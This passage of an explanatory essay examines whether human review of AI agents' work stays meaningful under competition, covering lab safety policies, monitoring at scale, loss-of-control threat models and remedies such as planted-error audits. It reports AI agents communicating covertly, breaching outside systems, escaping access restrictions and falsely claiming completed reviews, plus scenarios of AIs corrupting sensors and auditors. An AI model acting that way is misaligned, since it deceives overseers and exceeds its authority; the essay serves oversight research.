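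Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have set Anthropic back and publicly signaled that something was wrong. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. It could say in one that the overall risk is too high and explain why it is going ahead anyway, but they doubt that this would cause as much alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding risk reports. Since 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

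Anthropic did retain two promises that depend on its rivals. For the most capable models, the February policy requires it to delay development if it is clearly ahead, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them. These promises make sense if companies do best by copying each other, as they do in the middle range of the customer example. But neither promise applies to the most competitive case, in which two companies are level and neither can tell how careful the other is.

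The policy has since moved back a little. An April revision said that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so, though Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. Another April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. In July, Anthropic reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see a completely unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Having fewer informed readers could make an internal objection less likely, but the outside reviewers could make up for that.

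These revisions show that competition affects what a laboratory is willing to promise, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic skipped a safety check to keep up with competitors.

### How much agent activity do people have to watch?

In September 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. If each agent asked for one approval an hour and a person spent a minute on each request, the company would need 500 people reviewing requests at all times. Few organisations would pay for that, even if they had no competitors.

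Anthropic plans to have AI systems do much of the monitoring. In its February policy, it sets a goal of logging all critical AI-development activity and using AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and problems with training. It also warns that AI systems could in principle manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments. It therefore recommends very high standards of proof for any assessment of the threat these systems pose. An AI monitor can read far more than 500 people can, but whether it would notice what they would have noticed depends on the shared blind spots described earlier.

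In July 2026, OpenAI failed to notice extensive activity among its own agents. An independent investigation published in August by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, during which some of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

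Reading a single message from one agent to another would have shown that the agents weren't isolated. The volume of text therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, even though a person would need more than 190 hours to read all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each. The failure looks more like the missing access check at the invoice company, which a single test would also have exposed. METR's figures can't show whether OpenAI would have watched the agents more closely if it had had no competitors.

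### When have AI companies slowed down?

Competition does not always remove safeguards, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted delays. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement-learning training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, after its models breached three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

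In September, another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Delays like these set a company back when its competitors release new models every few weeks, so they are better evidence of review than a statement of principle. But most of them came after a failure that had become public or threatened to. They fit the version of the game in which errors hurt the company that makes them, and they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviews work when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

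The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In this case, a check before release stopped a planned product. However, the report rests on accounts of an internal decision, and OpenAI made that decision while regulators, senators and journalists were watching it closely. Under less scrutiny, the same test result might have led to a different decision.

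Some companies have also asked for help slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that urged the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead.

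Executives might support such a plan because they are worried, because they would like their competitors to slow down, or both. The two-company game doesn't distinguish between these motives, since each company earns more when both keep review than when both drop it, and so would welcome a rule binding both. Their commitments before any rule exists are a more useful sign of their motives. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. If the evaluators can see how the company reviews its agents' work, they could supply some of the information that rivals and customers lack. As of early October 2026, both promises were recent and had no record of results.

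People also remain involved in much of the work simply because agents still need them. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still required human intervention. OpenAI therefore has a strong competitive reason to keep those people, because many of the tasks would fail without them.

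Someone who rescues a stuck agent isn't necessarily reviewing its work, though. She may fix whatever stopped it and never look at the parts that ran smoothly, but she does see some of the work directly instead of reading a summary. As agents improve, they will get stuck less often, and the company will lose its commercial reason to keep her there well before it can be sure that the agents no longer make silent mistakes.

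## How could routine approval end in a loss of control that cannot be reversed?

When the invoice company finds its leak, it stops the leak by switching off the cache. People have recovered from much larger automated failures too. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and knocked more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. They were able to because the crash was obvious and enough people still understood the market to fix it.

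A delegation cascade ends in loss of control only if recoveries like this stop happening. Loss of control here means that people can't correct or stop AI systems without unacceptable losses. Missed errors alone are not enough to cause it, and five further steps are needed. First, the errors have to stay hidden or pass for success. Second, the people who could check the work directly have to disappear. Third, going back to less delegation has to become too expensive. Fourth, organisations that delegate more have to displace those that delegate less. Fifth, the institutions that could reverse these changes have to depend on the same AI systems. Experiments have shown the first step on a small scale, the next three are plausible, and the last is speculative.

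### Errors that stay hidden or look like success

Programmers have confidently approved code with defects that caused no visible errors, and AI agents have said they had completed reviews when they hadn't. These were single tasks, though, and the argument depends on serious errors staying hidden for years.

Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about how that could happen. Employers use an algorithm that predicts whether a job applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. The people it flags struggle to find work, and some turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide who to investigate, so they arrest more of the people it flagged. Anyone who checked the predictions against arrest records would conclude the algorithm worked well.

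Agreement among AI systems can be misleading in a similar way. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when an unusual case fools many similar agents at once, they all reach the same conclusion and none of them flags a problem. Whoever monitors them then sees what looks like a system working as intended.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), takes this much further in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and their plans have become too complicated for people to judge, so people judge the results. People catch the early failures, such as when one factory's AI colludes with auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. They respond sensibly by penalising any result that later turns out to be false, adding more sensors and auditing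 the auditors.

These fixes work for a long time, because an AI system can usually avoid a report of trouble most easily by preventing the trouble itself. But AI systems also come to build and maintain the sensors, and eventually they corrupt the sensors without leaving a trace in any report. Nothing like this final stage has happened. The earlier stages are more familiar, since companies already judge agents by test results and merge rates.

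### Losing the people who could check

Reviewers who rarely do the work themselves may forget how to do it, as Bainbridge feared, although no study has followed people who review AI agents for long enough to find out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another way to lose skills, "anticipatory disinvestment", which can start before agents are good enough to replace anyone. A student who expects AI to review most code in five years has less reason to spend those years learning to do it, and companies have less reason to train her. If enough people make the same choice, companies will need AI reviewers because they will have no human reviewers to hire.

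Setting up an AI system also teaches people about the work it will do. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that people who deploy a system today often have to understand it quite well, but that learning about a field and applying AI to it will likely be automated too.

The argument only works if a whole industry loses the skill. If only the invoice company forgets how access checks work, it can hire an engineer from elsewhere. AI tutors might also teach the skill better than colleagues did. In Christiano's 2021 story, people do have excellent tutors and are better educated than before, but the automated economy changes faster than they can learn about it. Whether people would fall behind in this way depends mostly on the pace of change. He guesses that going from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one could take anywhere from three to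 thirty years.

### When going back costs too much

Suppose restoring careful human review would cost the invoice company $1 million today, and that this cost rises 40% a year because engineers leave and other systems come to rely on code that only agents have read. Suppose also that a hidden fault will cost the company $3 million unless it restores review. If the company discovers the fault after three years, restoring review costs about $2.7 million, which is less than the fault would cost. After four years it costs about $3.8 million, and the company saves money by leaving the fault in place. The longer a fault stays hidden, the more likely it is that restoring review will cost more than the fault itself.

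The delegation can still be reversed. If the fault costs customers $50 million, a court can order the company to restore review, even if doing so doesn't save the company money. Society loses control irreversibly only if it could not bear the consequences of going back.

Critch and Russell compare this kind of dependence to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up having to protect the trees. Their human example is the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many places. This is good evidence that a society can take decades to escape a harmful dependence, but not that escape is impossible.

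In their most extreme story, fully automated companies supply most of what people need, so shutting them down would cause, at best, decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In Christiano's 2021 story, people still understand enough to stop the automated factories, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. A country would lose far less by shutting down if its rivals agreed to do the same.

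### How quickly would careful firms disappear?

Competition has already affected what AI companies promise. The claim that firms which keep careful review will shrink or fail goes further. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage, perhaps leaving them unable to compete at all. Dan Hendrycks made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that because AI systems differ and people copy the successful ones, competition between companies and between militaries will tend to spread systems that take over human roles and gain influence, even if few people wanted such systems.

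However, selection can be slow. Suppose firms without meaningful review have 5% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to other firms' sales grows 10% a year. They would take about 62 years to reach 95% of the market, or less than nine if the ratio doubled every year. Regulators would therefore have decades to act if review slowed firms only slightly, but very little time if it slowed them a lot.

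Careful firms could copy less careful rivals much faster than those rivals could drive them out of business, because a firm that is losing customers can drop its review step within a week. But flying became much safer over decades of fierce competition among airlines and aircraft makers. It is plausible that competition would erode review in markets where customers can't see the review and nobody enforces it.

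Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells one story in which software replaces managers first and another in which it replaces engineers first, and argues that the order hardly matters. In both, firms that automate faster make deals faster, prefer to trade with one another, and gradually form a "production web" that can run without people. A single firm that refused to join would change very little, because another would take its place.

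### Institutions that depend on the same systems

Governments and courts could still force firms to restore review, but competition between countries could undermine their efforts. In one version of Critch's story, they demand detailed reports on how the automated firms spend their money and how that spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

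Kulveit and colleagues give a more general reason institutions might not step in. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI systems did most of this work, a government could fund itself from AI profits and would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their people.

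The oil comparison supports only part of the claim. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes won't necessarily stop listening to them. But no government has yet been able to do without its citizens' work altogether, so there is little historical evidence about what would happen if one could.

Attempts to repair the damage may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, it gains economic power over people who are losing their economic influence on it. Officials who want to examine AI decisions may find those decisions too complex to review without using more AI.

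This argument requires all five steps to happen. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence about a 33% chance. At 50% each, the figure is about 3%. These percentages are examples, not estimates, but they show how much the conclusion depends on being confident about every step.

An irreversible disaster can also come from a single approval. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to detect attacks on themselves. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In another, human reviewers give the order, but they have public instructions to do so whenever the system reports an attack, so they have nothing to decide. A malfunction leads to the same catastrophic war in both versions.

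### Which versions need misaligned AI?

Here, an AI system is misaligned if it is trying to achieve something its operators don't want. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes failures that depend on such systems. Its first half covers what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", in which AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Police forces, for example, want to prevent crime, but they measure complaints and how safe people feel. AI systems eventually improve those figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People really do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

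In the second half, some systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well because that is the best way to get it. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of automation failures from which people can't recover. People could also lose control without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens, even though they still have formal authority.

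Christiano was describing what failure would look like. In a comment under the post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. His 2021 story also depends on misaligned systems, which pursue results that people will rate highly in hindsight, whether or not those results are good. He set it in a world where alignment is harder than he expects and society handles AI more competently than he expects, so its auditors are thorough.

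It is less clear whether Critch's production web needs misaligned AI. An automated chief executive that served its shareholders faithfully would presumably warn the board that the company was heading for disaster. But the board may have told it to stop consulting the board. Regular meetings keep decisions close to what the board wants, but they slow the company down, and its rivals have given them up. The chief executive warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well without the meetings, and the board, which has not been deceived, approves its own removal from the process.

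This only partly answers the objection, because a chief executive that served its shareholders well would also seek a deal with rivals to bring the meetings back. The story therefore holds only if such deals fail, perhaps because no company can check whether the others are keeping to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control even if no AI system is misaligned. Each system can do what its operator asks while the economy and the state drift away from what people want. In the milder outcome, people stay wealthy and economic growth looks excellent, but they have little influence over where that growth leads. In the worse outcome, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems put those resources to more profitable uses.

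Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that ordinary harms could combine into a catastrophe by weakening society's ability to respond. For instance, unemployment could destabilise governments while disinformation made it harder to agree on what to do. Wealthy people might also feel little urgency about failures in public hospitals if they could pay for private ones. Bales's assumptions rule out many familiar disaster stories. They are that many human-run governments and companies hold power and none dominates the world, that people can keep up with change, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit.

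Routine approval could end in what Bales calls "systemic control loss". In this scenario, organisations that refuse to delegate lose out to those that do, until AI systems make most of the central decisions. Any group that then stopped delegating on its own would fall behind, and people might lack the skills to work out what had gone wrong. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

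These differences affect how much alignment research could help. If researchers learned to make AI systems reliably pursue what their operators want, that would remove the main cause of disaster in Christiano's stories. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would still mostly hold, because the operators themselves are under pressure to delegate.

### Would accidents stop the process first?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. In their view, companies have good commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth using. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo built a strong safety record and kept growing,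 while Uber and Cruise gave up their programmes after serious accidents.

That reply is strong for accidents that everyone can see and trace to one company, but weaker for the invoice leak, which customers may never discover. Bales adds that companies have more reason to use cheap, unreliable AI when other people bear some of the harm from its mistakes. He also accepts that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which could reduce other harms from AI. The training pauses of 2026, most of which followed failures, fit this pattern.

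Evidence from the customer-support software company that doubled its output partly supports each side. As AI took over the coding, human review got thinner instead of becoming a larger part of the job. But the share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which is what one would expect if companies adopt AI only where it works.

In a 2019 post, Christiano gives a reason not to rely on accidents as warnings. People may put off expensive precautions until they get a clear warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one, and the first big failure could be one they can't recover from. This is possible, but the argument is hard to test because years without a serious accident would fit his account and Narayanan and Kapoor's equally well.

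In a comment on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that a partial loss of control could last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, but if they have already lost the power to undo it, they will go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the slow part of his story might look brief to an outsider. Shulman's better outcome requires people to notice the damage, which a long series of favourable reports would make less likely.

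### Can people use authority they have left unused?

People usually keep their formal authority when they delegate. Even in the scenario that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people may still vote and formally hold sovereignty, and the engineer at the invoice company still has her button. An optimist can reasonably say that keeping this authority is what matters, because people who have stopped checking can start again whenever they choose.

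But stopping a system takes much less knowledge than correcting it. A company where nobody can read the invoice code can still switch the system off. It can't work out which of last month's changes caused the leak, though, and it can't send invoices while the system is down, so its managers must choose between a faulty service and no service. For one company, this would be a temporary setback. If hospitals, banks and power grids all faced the same choice at once, people could still order a shutdown, but it would do enough harm to meet the narrow definition of lost control.

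People also need to know when to use their authority. In Christiano's 2021 story, people train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger. Some watchdogs always report that everything is fine. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. People investigate for a while, then grow numb to the warnings. The engineer would be in the same position if one AI reviewer approved every change, another objected to every change, and she could no longer read the code well enough to tell which was right.

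## What keeps review effective, and at what cost?

The engineer at the invoice company can still avoid that position. Her company can change what she reviews and test whether she is really reviewing it. Nearly every such measure takes some of her time, so the company first has to decide how she should spend it.

### How should a reviewer spend 40 checks a day?

Suppose the company's agents now produce 1,000 changes a day, and the engineer has eight hours to review them. A proper check takes 12 minutes, so she can do 40. She opens the code and the agent's log instead of relying on the summary, and she catches 70% of the defects in the changes she checks. Or she can skim all 1,000 at about 29 seconds each.

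Twenty of the day's changes are defective. Ten of them look risky, for instance because they touch payments. The other ten contain silent defects and look routine, as the invoice cache did. A skim catches 15% of the first group and 1% of the second. The company also has software that scores each change for risk. The 40 highest-scoring changes include six of the risky-looking defects and none of the silent ones, and the top 30 include five. All these rates are invented, but they give the following average catches per day:

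| Plan | Risky-looking defects caught (of 10) | Silent defects caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 changes | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Check 40 at random | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Check the 40 riskiest | 4.2 | 0 |
| Check the 30 riskiest and 10 others at random | 3.5 | 0.07 |

Checking a random 40 changes, or 4% of the total, catches 2.8% of any kind of defect if each check finds 70% of the defects present. Skimming does better if it catches more than 2.8%, and risk-based selection does better if the risk score puts more than 4% of the defects among the 40 changes checked. Both methods catch more of the defects that look risky than random checks do, but not more of the silent ones.

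If every defect does equal damage, the engineer should check the riskiest changes. The mixed plan prevents more harm if a silent defect does more than about nine times as much damage as a risky-looking one, and purely random checks are best if it does more than about 16 times as much. With equal damage, skimming would be best only if it caught more than 21% of all defects, which might happen if most changes were a few lines long. She probably couldn't skim to the same standard all day. In a study cited in a 2018 newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

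No plan in the table catches even a quarter of the defects, and checking every change properly would take 25 engineers. The ten random checks in the mixed plan catch few defects, but they can reveal what the company's risk score misses. Over 20 working days, they have about a three in four chance of finding at least one silent defect, and the company can then adjust the score to flag similar defects.

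Anthropic relies on risk-based selection at a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calculates the proportions from Anthropic's published figures. AI monitors flag about 100,000 of roughly 50 to 100 million agent transcripts a week. Software then filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

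Reading transcripts at random couldn't replace those monitors. People who read 50 random transcripts a week would find a problem that occurs in one transcript in 10,000 only about once every four years. Random reading could still reveal common problems that the monitors never flag.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record what human review AI-written work received, and whether its defects were found during review, before release or after release. They could do this for random samples of the work. A company with such records could replace the invented rates in the table with its own. The paper rates the feasibility of keeping these records as only low to moderate, partly because people and AI systems often write different parts of the same piece of work.

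### Do planted errors show whether reviewers are looking?

A company can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

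Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport, which added fake threats to 2.9% of bags. After about 100 tests, a screener's score was reliable enough for a rough comparison with colleagues (a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people). The number needed later rose to 189 because average scores had passed 90%, which made good screeners harder to tell apart.

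The scores also predicted who would catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

If one of the engineer's 40 daily checks were a planted defect, it would take up 2.5% of her review time. Collecting 100 results would take about five months, and the company might have replaced the agents by then. A team of ten could do it in two weeks, which would give a rough estimate of the team's catch rate. The company would also need a reliable way to remove planted defects that reviewers approved.

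Planted errors can also improve people's performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, adding extra screens with known targets raised the catch rate for the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters that resembled the most frequently planted target, but didn't inspect more letters overall. In another experiment, planting one kind of target didn't help students find a second kind that the researchers never planted. A company that planted only missing access checks might therefore get better at finding those, but not at finding ignored refunds.

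It takes work to plant errors that are hard enough to test a reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The invoice leak was also an error of omission, because a check was missing.

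Apollo has planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They note that the result would probably overstate how well review works, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

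### Fewer requests and more friction

Planting errors can show that a reviewer is overloaded, but it doesn't give her more time. A company can cap the number of requests she receives and reserve human approval for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a version of this. Agents would do routine, reversible work under standing permissions. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a person approved it.

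Tomašev and colleagues recommend adding "cognitive friction", such as requiring a reviewer to justify an approval. Too many requests would cause approval fatigue, so they want the system to let routine work through and require more effort from reviewers only when a task is uncertain or unusual.

This works only if the system can tell the tasks apart, and the invoice cache looked routine. Sending the engineer every change where an agent had written "presumably" would have caught it, along with many harmless changes. The type of friction matters too. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets.

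Another part of the framework could recreate the problem it is meant to solve. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, A checks B's work directly but relies on B's signed statement that it checked C's. The signature proves who approved the work, but not how closely they examined it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, which would help if the certifier tested which errors B catches. The framework is a proposal, and they report no test of it.

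A company can also choose agents that need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. For each system to reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. A company that compared only their accuracy could do about a third more review than necessary.

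A cap on reviews leaves some work waiting. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week. They accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that it could speed up enough.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, August 2026) proposes a cap for fields where anyone can submit work and review capacity grows slowly, such as patents, court filings and academic peer review. The review load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3), while halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

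Under Naito's plan, a patent office might limit its examiners to a combined 100 hours of review a week and carry over any remaining applications. It would estimate the burden of each application from things software can count, such as pages and claims, so that examiners wouldn't have to spend time deciding what to admit. Unusually complex applications, or those beyond an applicant's allowance, would go through a slower route, where a verified person would have to spend time waiting for each one so that nobody could use AI to submit thousands with almost no effort. Regular audits with planted errors would show whether the examiners were still reviewing properly.

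The cap keeps examiners from being overloaded, but applicants can still face delays. If submissions keep growing faster than capacity, the office must either admit a shrinking share of them or let its backlog grow without limit. In Naito's simulations, the plan postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening the review staff. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and Naito presents the plan as a way to gain time. The invoice company can more simply tell its agents to produce fewer changes, but it would then lose the speed that made the agents attractive.

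### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A company can make a second check more independent than most hospital double checks by having reviewers commit to a judgment before they see anyone else's. This is the first step in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a proposed procedure for checking AI judgments in science. Reviewers establish the answer independently, keep a verified copy, and later recalculate the AI's figures from the original inputs.

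In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own decision first. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these interfaces than with ones that only explained the AI's answer. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that let its staff choose their interface might end up with the least effective one.

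The engineer can't write every change herself before looking at the agent's version, because the company would gain nothing by using agents. She could instead spend two minutes per change writing down what it must do to be safe, such as refuse a customer's request for someone else's invoice, and then look for a test that shows it does this. This would reduce the number of changes she can check each day from 40 to 34.

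A second reviewer is more useful if it doesn't share the first one's model, information or incentives. Models from different companies made very similar forecasting errors, but *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that the planted errors they caught were "surprisingly uncorrelated". This is encouraging because finding planted errors is closer to code review than forecasting is. But the benchmark didn't count false alarms, and each extra AI reviewer could give the engineer more comments to read. The company may also need to give the second model more information, such as the old code.

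### Regular practice without AI

The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* recommends that reviewers regularly practice without AI to keep their skills from fading, and compares this to the requirement that pilots sometimes fly without autopilot. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do faster. For junior staff, the system would choose tasks slightly beyond their ability and gradually withdraw the AI's help.

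If the engineer spent half a day every two weeks writing code unaided, she would lose about 5% of her review time, or two checks a day. This seems a small loss if it keeps her able to notice a missing access check. But neither source tests how much practice is enough, or whether writing code preserves the skill of reviewing it.

### Rules that bind competitors alike

All these measures take time or money, so a company may lose business if it adopts them and its competitors don't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for "safety floors", checks that every company must carry out for certain kinds of task, even when skipping them would save time. Their examples include finance and health data.

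The EU already has a rule of this kind. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the law generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The hospital studies suggest that this separation will be hard to enforce.

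The EU has postponed the high-risk rules containing these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum article, a company can't avoid the rule by adding a token human review. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A human signature at the end of a chain may therefore not satisfy Article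 22 if an algorithm effectively made the decision earlier.

Neither article would have required anyone to review the invoice cache properly. An agent that writes invoicing code is probably not a high-risk system, and a code change is not a decision about a particular person. Other parts of the GDPR could still make the company liable for the leak, but only after it had happened.

Outside evaluators could check whether companies review as they claim to. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit some, and METR's earlier work suggests what to expect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, says that the companies did not make METR redact anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated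 research and publicly concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

METR has therefore been willing to disagree with a company it depends on for access. But it can judge only what the company lets it see, and readers may see even less. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was redacted from METR's later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run.

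### Do oversight rules make unsafe systems look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies can do harm by helping to legitimise faulty algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm. That person may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it.

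One reply is that Green's criticism applies to one kind of oversight, in which people judge a system's outputs one at a time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using agents. They propose that people set an agent's rules, limits and values in advance, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. People would then inspect the agent's records afterwards and revise the rules. They argue that this is still human oversight and arguably in line with Article 14.

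Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. She can't approve dozens of messages an hour, but she can tell it never to disclose unpublished work and to pass certain requests to her. The invoice company could likewise have ruled that no change may return a customer's data without an access check. That rule would have stopped the cache, but someone would have had to think of it first. Baum and colleagues accept that rules can fail at this stage, when the agent interprets them, when it follows them, or when people inspect the results. Inspection can also bring back the original problem if the agent writes the explanations that people inspect.

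Defenders of light review could also reply that rubber-stamping doesn't matter as long as the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that the total number of serious failures matters more than the rate. If an AI system makes half as many mistakes per decision as people do but handles three times as many decisions, it will make 50% more mistakes in total.

The most promising reply accepts much of Green's case and changes what the rules require. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions that only people may authorise, then report how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals. An engineer who approved everything would fail this test, however many approval steps her company had. The regulator would have to choose the flawed proposals or have an outside evaluator do so, since a company would have good reason to make its own test easy.
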